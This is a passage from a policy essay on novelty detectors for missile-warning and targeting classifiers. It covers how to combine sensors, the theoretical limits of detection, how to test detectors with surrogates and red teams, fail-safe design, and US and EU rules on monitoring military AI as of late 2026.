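The absence of a radar report is therefore evidence against an attack only if the radar is working. If a working radar would detect 99% of attacks in its view, its failure to find one by the expected time makes an attack about 100 times less likely. If the radar has been knocked out, the damage may be a reason to worry more.

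### New satellites and radars

The Pentagon is adding far more satellites than radars. GAO (2025) described plans for at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, some for communications and others for warning and tracking. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) reported that the Space Development Agency plans to award contracts for a new batch every two years and replace each batch roughly five years after launch. It urged the agency to be more realistic about the risks to this plan. Shortages have already delayed one missile-warning programme's first launch to May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Calls for Coordinated Management of U.S. Military Space Supply Risks* (2026).

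Frequent replacement would keep changing the infrared data, so novelty detectors on that channel would need regular recalibration. Radar could be a valuable fallback during each change. Hayes lists fixed American warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England. Newer transportable radars could extend their coverage if commanders placed them closer to a launch area. Saltini and colleagues describe one, delivered in May 2025, with longer range and better software for distinguishing warheads from other objects.

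Two infrared satellites shouldn't count as dual phenomenology, even if they fly in different orbits and come from different companies. Comparing their data can reveal some errors, because a reflection that dazzles one satellite may be invisible from another angle, and a failing sensor on one will not affect the other. Two views also locate a plume in three dimensions. But both satellites could mistake a space launch for a missile launch, and cloud can hide a launch from both. If the same ground software processes their data, its faults can affect the results from both.

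### A rule for combining the sensors

The safest design gives each type of sensor its own processing, training data and novelty detector, and records the assessment from each type before any software combines the assessments. A combined estimate can still direct operators' attention, but it should never count as confirmation. Richter and Tom likewise see signs of a real safeguard in separate assessments for each sensor type and in merged results that are used only as advice.

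Each channel also needs to report "nothing detected", "unable to observe" and "no answer because the track is unfamiliar" as separate states. If the display were blank in all three cases, an operator could take the blank from a destroyed radar or an abstaining classifier as a sign that there is no threat.

The main objection to waiting for a second sensor is that it delays a true warning. The delay matters most to planners who want to strike before the enemy can fire again. According to the National Security Archive, American war plans classed Soviet nuclear forces and command centres as "time urgent" targets, and being able to hit them quickly after a warning became a lasting priority. Richter and Tom find a similar emphasis on speed in China, where an official publication praised the head of a Rocket Force research office for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

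Strictly requiring two sensors to agree would also cause missed warnings. If each channel detects 99% of attacks, requiring both misses about 2%. If there is also a 30% chance that the enemy has disabled the radar, the miss rate rises to about 31%. An enemy could therefore block confirmation of an attack by destroying the radar first.

These are strong reasons to let one sensor alone trigger reversible steps, such as alerting senior officers or preparing bombers for take-off. Launching nuclear missiles should still require two independent detections. An enemy might sometimes prevent the second detection, but submarines could retaliate later.

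## Testing a detector without examples of what it must catch

Engineers can measure a novelty detector's false-flag rate with ordinary data. If it flags 520 of 10,000 familiar tracks, and the tracks are independent, its true false-flag rate is very probably between 4.8% and 5.6%. Measuring the share of novelties it misses would require a similar sample of the weapons, faults and conditions it will encounter in future, which nobody has. Conformal calibration doesn't help, because it limits only false novelty flags. Any reported miss rate is therefore measured on substitutes and depends on how they were chosen.

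### When learning is possible

Theorists have asked whether any method could learn to detect novelties from familiar data alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as required to the best available detector for every novelty in an agreed range.

Detection is not learnable if the detector must handle every possible kind of unfamiliar input. Some unfamiliar inputs may produce the same measurements as familiar ones, as when a missile looks identical to a reflection. The best way to treat such an input depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and familiar data contain no information about that.

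Even when familiar and unfamiliar tracks don't overlap, any finite set of familiar tracks is consistent with many boundaries between them, and those tracks alone can't show which boundary is right. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that no detector design can overcome this problem, even with no limit set in advance on the amount of familiar data.

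The key condition is what Fang and colleagues call compatibility. For any margin of error ε, however small, there must be one detector h for which

R_in(h) ≤ lowest possible R_in + ε

R_out(h) ≤ lowest possible R_out + ε

where R_in is the average error on familiar inputs and R_out the average error on a novelty. The second line has to hold for every novelty that might turn up alongside the same familiar data. In plain words, a single detector must be nearly as good as possible on familiar inputs and on each possible novelty at once. If the measurements are bounded and there are only finitely many possible familiar sources, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds.

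Suppose familiar plumes have a brightness between 4 and 6. If a new missile's plume might be below 3 or above 7, a detector that accepts only values from 4 to 6 flags it either way, so the condition holds. If the new plume might also be between 5 and 5.5, the condition fails, because no detector can flag a plume in that range and still accept all the familiar ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri also have a more hopeful result. Suppose every novelty lies more than a known distance τ from all familiar inputs. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will then never miss a novelty, and its false flags will become rarer as training examples fill in the familiar region.

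This can take an enormous amount of data. If familiar tracks were spread evenly over ten features, each running from 0 to 1, and τ were 0.1, covering them would take at least 3.9 billion examples. Real tracks probably occupy a much smaller region, which is one reason detectors work better in practice than the theorems might suggest. The theorems also concern whole ranges of novelties, so they don't imply that a particular detector will miss a particular missile.

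The greater difficulty for missile warning is τ itself. Engineers cannot estimate it from familiar data because it depends on weapons they have never seen. Unlike natural variation, an enemy's disguise is meant to make τ small.

### Substitutes for the missing novelties

The simplest substitute for the missing examples is a class the engineers already have. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), Mondal, Xie and colleagues from the defence company RTX and Yale University removed some classes at random and trained a network on the rest. They then adjusted the detector's settings until it separated the removed classes from the others as well as possible. For a dataset with ten classes, they used 50 random splits so that the result would not depend on a single split. They then attached the detector to the original network, which had trained on all ten classes.

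For detectors with several settings, tuning on the removed classes worked much better than tuning on random noise. One such detector had an AUROC of 86.2% on a similar collection of unfamiliar photographs, compared with 71.8% after tuning on noise. But the removed classes are all near novelties, and tuning on them can favour that kind. On a collection of 1,000 classes, tuning another detector on removed classes instead of a benchmark's own outliers raised its AUROC for near novelties from 76.8% to 78.1% but lowered it for far novelties from 95.3% to 91.9%.

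Holding out a known type of missile tests whether the detector can recognise a missile of roughly that kind as new. The test can mislead because the held-out tracks come from the same satellites, regions and years as the rest, and because intelligence agencies already know about every held-out missile. There are also few types to hold out, and the choice of which to leave out can change the result considerably, as Lee and Kim found with radar images of vehicles.

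Engineers can simulate missiles that nobody has built. They can vary one property at a time, such as engine temperature, to find the point at which the detector stops raising flags, which is useful even if no enemy ever builds the missile. But *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) notes that training on outliers works less well when they don't resemble the anomalies that later appear. A simulated test can also be too easy. If one plume model generates both the training outliers and the test missiles, the detector may do well by recognising artefacts of that model, and both sets will lack any physics the designers left out.

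Some evidence supports using synthetic data. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* used synthetic outliers to choose one detector setting and got nearly the same value as with real ones. However, choosing a setting is easier than measuring a miss rate. If synthetic missiles were all easier to detect than real ones, they could still lead to the right setting, but the miss rate measured on them would be too low.

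Exercises can use physical surrogates, such as a target missile with a modified engine or an inflatable launcher parked in a field. The real sensor then records a real object, including noise and clutter that a simulator might omit. The disadvantage is that the defender's engineers build the surrogate with their own materials and their own idea of what an enemy would do. Surrogates are also expensive, so a programme may fly the same one repeatedly, which tests the detector under different skies but against only one new missile.

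A red team, a group that plays the enemy, looks for inputs that defeat the detector. Any such input proves a weakness, but if the team finds none, engineers have learned only that these people, with this much time and access, didn't succeed. The detector's miss rate in this test doesn't estimate its miss rate on sensor faults or new commercial rockets, because the team chose its inputs to cause misses. It may be a better guide to how the detector would perform against a deliberate enemy, provided the team could use everything the enemy could.

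Replaying historical alarms tests a detector on surprises that nobody designed. But there are few such alarms, the raw data may not survive, and a modern satellite would have recorded the same events differently. It is also unclear how to score some results. A detector that scores sensor tracks should flag nothing in the June 1980 alarm, because a faulty chip downstream of the sensors caused it, but that result would not show that the detector could catch a fault.

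A better form of replay uses recent data in the order they arrived. Engineers could train a detector only on tracks recorded before April 2024, fix its threshold, and then run it on tracks from Iran's attack that month. They could repeat this for each later conflict and each new satellite. The unfamiliar data would be real, and no designer would have selected them. However, the engineers would still know what happened in 2024 and might choose features that suited it.

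All these substitutes lose value with repeated use. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that developers of software that answers questions about images had often used the out-of-distribution test set to choose between models. This inflated their scores and defeated the test's purpose, which was to simulate unknown data. Suppose twenty detectors each catch 80% of novelties, and engineers try all of them on the same 50 novelties. Chance alone will usually make the best one catch about 45, or 90%. If the engineers report that figure, the detector's miss rate will appear to be 10% when it is really 20%.

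### How many novelties a test needs

The 95% limit on the error rate of a classifier that passes every test case also applies to a detector that catches all n novelties in a test. It is the miss rate p at which such a clean result, with probability (1 − p)^n, would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 novelties, a tester therefore needs to run it on about 3,000 novelties without a miss. If the detector misses one, the tester needs about 4,700.

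Those 3,000 novelties have to be distinct. Suppose engineers take 300 images of each of ten decoys, and the detector flags them all. A detector that catches one image of a decoy will probably catch most of the others, so the test is closer to ten trials than to 3,000. With ten trials, the upper bound on the miss rate is 26%. Repainting or turning a decoy doesn't add a trial.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models software whose chance of failing a test depends on whether it failed the previous one. In some of the paper's scenarios, a long run without failures justified less confidence than a run with a few failures, probably because an unbroken run is also what one would expect if every test repeated the first. Salako and Zhao found that assuming the tests are independent is sometimes harmless, but an assessor has to check.

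Evidence from outside the test can reduce the number of trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes this for self-driving cars, because showing very low failure rates by failure-free driving alone could take an infeasible amount of it. In the simplest version of the method, assessors state how confident they are, before testing, that the failure rate meets a strict engineering goal. They then make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement. If θ is their confidence that the miss rate is at most ε, and b is the miss rate they need to rule out, their confidence after n clean trials is at least

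θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

If engineers start with 90% confidence that the detector's miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, testing it on about 830 novelties, instead of 3,000, would be enough to give 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The initial 90% needs its own justification. Engineers might have one for sensor faults, which follow known physics, but it is hard to see what could justify such confidence about an enemy's next decoy.

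Small tests are much better at exposing a poor detector than at confirming a good one. If a detector misses 40 of 100 distinct novelties, its miss rate on novelties of that kind is probably between 30% and 50%. Existing detectors perform poorly enough on near novelties that most programmes would learn a great deal from the first 100 and have little use for the other 2,900.

### Whether benchmark rankings carry over

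When a programme has no novel examples of its own to test on, the evidence is against choosing the detector that ranks highest on public benchmarks. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) found that no detector was consistently best across 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. With all the training data, the Mahalanobis distance beat the method of Liang and colleagues on 12 of the 16 pairs, but with a tenth of the data it won on only three. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared 40 methods on four benchmarks and found no overall winner either.

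In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on models that match images to written names. Every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89% on at least one of the 17 collections of familiar images. In a separate comparison across three models, changing only the model changed the best detector in 7 of 13 cases. One detector used a large dictionary to supply names of things outside the known classes. Its FPR95 was 13 points lower than a simpler score's on ordinary photographs, but 38 points higher on handwritten digits.

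Some scores, such as energy, reflect how strongly an image matches the known classes, while others, such as softmax, reflect only how far the best class stands out. On photographs of birds, the strength of the match separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of about 2%, compared with 23% for a score that ignored it. De la Jara and colleagues required an image to pass on both measures as well as on the original score, which lowered one detector's average FPR95 from 38.1% to 28.8%. On average, that detector still accepted more than a quarter of the unfamiliar images.

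Rankings can change even more between fields. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on microscope images, surgical video and brain scans. Detectors that use the network's features generally did best, whereas those that use its class scores had done better on natural photographs. The energy score had an average AUROC of 48.8% on near novelties, slightly worse than guessing. In one case, the network assigned an average probability of 79% to familiar pictures of a surgical grasper and 94% to unfamiliar robotic instruments that it mistook for graspers.

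The best detector in that study, which combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, had an average AUROC of 96.1% on near novelties. But its performance dropped sharply on images from the same scanner and institution that differed only in cell type, so it had mostly been detecting changes of equipment. The researchers had also tuned the detectors on samples from the same near-novelty collections, an advantage that missile-warning engineers would not have.

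Far novelties were not always easier to detect than near ones. On surgical video, the second-best detector had an AUROC of 81.1% for near novelties and 55.3% for images from entirely different medical fields. In *MOOD*, detectors of a type that commonly has an AUROC above 85% on image benchmarks barely beat guessing on materials data.

### Designing components to fail safely

Nuclear weapon engineers faced a similar problem, because they could not collect enough accidents to measure how safe their weapons were. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. One had four safety mechanisms, and the accident damaged or activated three of them, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that surviving a few crashes was no basis for calculating the chance of surviving all future ones.

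In 1968 the Pentagon set a limit of one in a million on the chance that an accident would cause a nuclear detonation. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that a weapon meets this limit would take three million accidents without a detonation. Donnell (2011) argues in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that it is "impossible to test-in safety", because no number of destructive tests could cover the uncertainty about what an accident might involve.

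Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of this work, instead designed weapons to become inoperable in an accident. A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts needed for a detonation. A switch called a strong link lets energy through only after receiving a complex pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier is a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to work and that fails early. In Donnell's example of a fire, the weak link fails at 300°F and the strong link at 1,100°F. The weapon therefore becomes inoperable long before the strong link can let energy through, whatever started the fire.

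This makes testing more manageable. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of separate safety systems, as with two types of sensor, to reach a combined rate of one in a million, though Weaver cautions that this works only if the failures are independent. They can test a component's melting point without listing every possible crash. They still use simulations and physical tests, but mainly to check that the parts behave as the design requires.

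A novelty detector is more like the accelerometers and barometers in older bombs than like a weak link. Heat destroys a weak link without anything having to recognise a fire, but a detector has to recognise the danger before it can respond. The accelerometers and barometers were supposed to enable the weapon only in the right conditions, but an accidental drop could produce the same readings as a deliberate one, much as a good decoy produces the same readings as a warhead.

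A warning system also has no state that is safe in every case. If it stops reporting, it could miss an attack, whereas a weapon that cannot detonate is safe, even if it is useless. Weapon designers face a similar conflict, which Weaver calls the "Always/Never" problem, because a weapon must always work when ordered to and never otherwise. In the 1950s the Army resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads because it might stop them from working.

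Part of the approach carries over. Software could display every track by default and hide one only while several conditions hold: the approved version is running, the sensor has passed a recent calibration, and the satellite and viewing angle are among those in the acceptance tests. If any check failed or was overdue, the hidden tracks would reappear. Engineers can test each condition thoroughly because none requires an example of an unknown weapon. The novelty detector would then mainly need to catch new missiles seen by familiar satellites.

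### What a test report could claim

A defensible report would limit each claim to the evidence behind it. For an imaginary detector, the claims might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It wrongly flags 4.8–5.6% of tracks like those recorded from January to June | 520 flags on 10,000 familiar tracks, none used in training or calibration |
| It misses 6–30% of new designs like those in the test | 6 misses among 40 distinct surrogates |
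| A team with full access to the software can defeat it in two days | The red team's successful inputs |
| It misses fewer than 1% of an enemy's new missiles | None |

The second claim needs the most explanation. The report should describe who chose the 40 surrogates, how they differ, and whether anyone who tuned the detector had seen them. It should also give the number of detectors the engineers tried and the results for each group of surrogates. A detector that catches every new engine but no new flight path could still have a respectable average, so De la Jara and colleagues recommend also reporting the worst case.

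The report should also state the assumed gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in physical terms. For example, it might state that the detector reliably flags plumes at least 30% dimmer than any in the training data, but often accepts plumes that are dimmer by less than that. Intelligence analysts could then judge whether an enemy is likely to build an engine whose plume falls within the gap, which they can do better than the software's developers.

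Finally, the claims need an expiry condition. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Retraining the classifier changes the features that the detector scores, which invalidates the measured miss rate even if the detector itself is unchanged. A new satellite also invalidates it, because the familiar data changes. Engineers can reuse the surrogates in the next test only if they kept them out of the retraining.

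## What defence policy requires of self-monitoring

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for military AI. Under the fifth, "governable", the department committed to building AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and to having a way to switch off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. A novelty detector does not fully meet any of these three requirements (detect, avoid and switch off).

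The principle's requirement to detect unintended consequences is the closest match to novelty detection, but a novelty detector only checks whether inputs are unfamiliar. It would miss a classifier's wrong answer about a familiar missile, which is an unintended consequence.

Abstention keeps a classifier from misleading anyone with a wrong answer, but in missile warning a missing answer can also do harm.

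A detector can provide a reason to switch a system off, but an officer or a separate automatic rule has to act on it. Software with an off switch and no detector would satisfy this part of the principle. The wording also covers only systems that have already misbehaved, whereas the Personnel Reliability Program can suspend people before they make a mistake.

The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that drafted the principles, had recommended systems that could disengage or deactivate automatically, according to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*. The final text does not specify whether a person or the software should disengage or deactivate the system. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* reports that Jack Shanahan, the general then in charge of the Pentagon's AI centre, attributed most of the wording changes to lawyers.

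### From the principle to the weapons directive

The principle did not oblige any programme to install a specific device or pass a specific test. In 2022 the Pentagon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* proposed a testing framework that would include real-time monitoring and measures of an algorithm's confidence. This framework comes close to a fitness check, but it was a goal for the department. Also, an algorithm's confidence often stays high on unfamiliar inputs.

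The binding rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the original version, required interfaces to give operators "traceable feedback on system status" and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) added the ethical principles, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

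One rule in the directive resembles abstention. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other environmental limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. A targeting classifier could hardly meet this requirement without some way to detect changed conditions. But the directive leaves the method to the designers, and a reviewer might accept a clock and a satellite-navigation receiver as sufficient.

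The directive also requires realistic testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a system must be tested again if it changes, for example through machine learning. This rule does not clearly apply when the outside world changes, such as when an enemy introduces a new missile.

Missile-warning software is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover it. The directive does cover a targeting classifier that is part of a weapon, but it is unclear whether it covers software that only suggests targets to an analyst. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain" (the software and steps that lead from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system.

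### What is in force in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. No update seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The Pentagon is also reorganising around autonomous weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

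President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) drops the word "governable" and requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. The definition does not mention inputs, although a programme could choose to monitor them as part of a system's operation. Robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which developers could pursue by training a classifier to generalise, without adding an out-of-distribution detector.

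The memorandum also ordered a policy on AI in national security systems that would be as consistent as practical with the rules the Office of Management and Budget issued for civilian agencies in 2025. Those rules require agencies to monitor high-impact AI for changes in its data or context of use. If the new policy included the same requirement, warning software might have to be monitored for drift.

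The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 puts more weight on speed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They contrast this with the defence act for fiscal year 2026, in which Congress told the department to weigh the drawbacks of delay against security risks.

The same act requires, by June 2027, a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, covering performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles. The department must then assess its "major" systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A missile-warning classifier used by a few crews could therefore be excluded, however serious its errors might be.

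None of these documents expressly requires software to check whether its inputs are familiar. They encourage monitoring in general terms and leave each programme to decide what to monitor.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed more detailed rules in mid-2026 in drafts of the next defence act (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*; Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

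| | House committee draft | Senate committee draft | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons, and AI that materially influences decisions on using force | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Uses of AI designated "high-consequence" |
| Monitoring | Testing, auditability and rapid revalidation | Adequate monitoring data for controllers | Continuous monitoring after deployment |
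| Response to trouble | A programme for reporting AI incidents | Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control; a record of failures and near misses | Fallback procedures; a way to refer uncertain or anomalous outputs to people |

The House draft would resolve the unclear status of software that only recommends targets. Gillibrand's bill comes closest to requiring a fitness check for warning software, because its definition of high-consequence uses covers nuclear command, control and communications, which normally includes early warning. But the bill does not specify what to monitor, so a contractor could comply by recording only crashes and slow responses.

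Basumallik and colleagues warned that the final defence act could differ substantially from both committee drafts. Any new rule would also need people to enforce it. The Senate draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### Why nuclear human-control rules leave warning software open

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, promised human involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Read literally, "informing" covers missile warning. But the commitment sets no standard for the software those humans rely on. A classifier could filter out a real missile track without violating the commitment, as long as an officer approved the resulting report.

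Congress used narrower language in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The act's statement of policy, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, protects "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Missile warning comes before those decisions, so this language barely covers it. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would go further by banning AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but a classifier that wrongly reports an attack does not make that decision.

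Presidents Biden and Xi said jointly in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior director for arms control, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, though it showed that both countries had the same intent.

Guidance accompanying a 2024 US national security memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded both. Its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

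Officials deliberately left early warning open to AI. Chris McGuire, who worked on the policy at the White House, told ChinaTalk that it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command and control entirely, because it will greatly improve early warning. He wanted the restriction to apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons. That restriction is sensible, but it does not cover software that gives the decision-maker wrong information.

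### More specific civil rules

Civil aviation guidance is much more explicit about inputs. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency says a system should monitor whether the inputs to a learned component stay within the component's operating domain, in both range and distribution, and tell the user when they don't.

An input can fall within the range of the training data but outside its distribution, so the two need separate checks. Suppose engineers trained software to find runways from heights of 50 to 300 metres and distances of 500 to 5,000 metres. An image taken from 300 metres up and 500 metres away passes both range checks. But aircraft are rarely that high so close to a runway, so the training data may contain no such image, and only a distribution check would flag it. Dario and colleagues built monitors for runway images that combine these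 kinds of checks.

An industry standard, ASTM F3269, describes "run-time assurance", in which a complex function controls the aircraft while a simpler monitor compares its behaviour with limits that engineers can verify. If the function is about to exceed a limit, a switch gives control to a simpler backup, which might level the wings or climb. Engineers can test the backup by conventional methods, so they don't have to prove that the complex function is always right.

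UN Regulation 157 is binding in the many countries that apply it to automated lane-keeping on motorways. It requires the car to recognise when it is leaving the conditions it was approved for and ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds before beginning a manoeuvre to stop safely.

These rules work because designers can describe the permitted conditions in advance and provide a safe fallback for when conditions change. Designers of warning software can also describe known conditions, such as which satellite is observing and from what angle, but a safe fallback is harder to provide. The simplest fallback for a classifier that hides false tracks is to display every track. If the classifier normally hides 80% of false tracks, switching it off leaves operators with five times as many at once, possibly during an attack.

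### A proposed risk assessment for nuclear command systems

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes that five offices, including US Strategic Command and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads, jointly write a framework for assessing AI before it enters nuclear command systems. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. The memo also recommends adding the AI office and the research agency DARPA to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal and currently has no members who specialise in AI.

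The framework would cover invented or false outputs, excessive trust by operators, and cyberattacks. Its best idea is to test the software together with its users in realistic conditions, including when the users are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests could show whether operators understand an abstention or treat it as "all clear".

The proposal has two weaknesses as a basis for a fitness check. Its account of false outputs is mostly about generative AI, whereas a warning classifier fails by choosing the wrong label from a fixed list. Officials also make the assessment when they consider adopting a system, so they would need to add a rule for when to repeat it. A new satellite or a sustained rise in novelty flags would be an obvious trigger.

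### Whether to require a detector

The main argument for a binding requirement is that programmes under pressure to move fast will leave out anything that isn't required. The Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 request for warning software did not require a novelty detector, though adding one to a finished classifier would usually cost little. A requirement would also make developers write down which conditions they consider familiar and keep the kind of records that investigators often lacked after the Patriot shootdowns.

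The first objection is that the detector could become a formality. A detector that flags inputs at random could satisfy a rule that limits only false novelty flags. A rule could also limit missed novelties, but no test can show that a detector meets that limit for weapons nobody has seen.

A mandatory detector might also give commanders false confidence. Suppose one track in 100 comes from a new missile, and the detector accepts 95% of familiar tracks and misses 60% of new ones. That is slightly better than the best result on the near novelties in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. If the detector doesn't flag a track, the chance that the track is new falls only from 1% to about 0.6%. An officer who saw a green light marked "inputs normal" would probably be more reassured than such a small drop justifies.

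Automatic deactivation is the most dangerous version of the requirement. It could switch off a whole-scene classifier during a real nuclear attack. An enemy could also cause a shutdown by making ordinary inputs look strange. This vulnerability would conflict with the June 2026 memorandum, which directs agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable AI that American forces depend on.

These objections rule out a requirement simply to install a detector and switch the system off when it flags an input. They are weaker against a rule that sets out how to handle a flag. For warning software, the rule could require flagged tracks to stay on the operator's screen, forbid automatic shutdown, and name the officer who decides on duty status. The developer would have to report the detector's results on distinct test weapons and retest it after each retraining. For a targeting classifier, the rule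 could require the weapon to hold fire on a flagged target until an operator confirms it, with separate procedures for self-defence.

Legislators should leave the choice of detector to engineers, because the best method on one benchmark is often mediocre on another. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed laws on autonomous weapons should expire after one or two years unless Congress renews them. The same limit would suit a detector requirement, so that programmes don't keep installing a method for years after engineers have found a better one.
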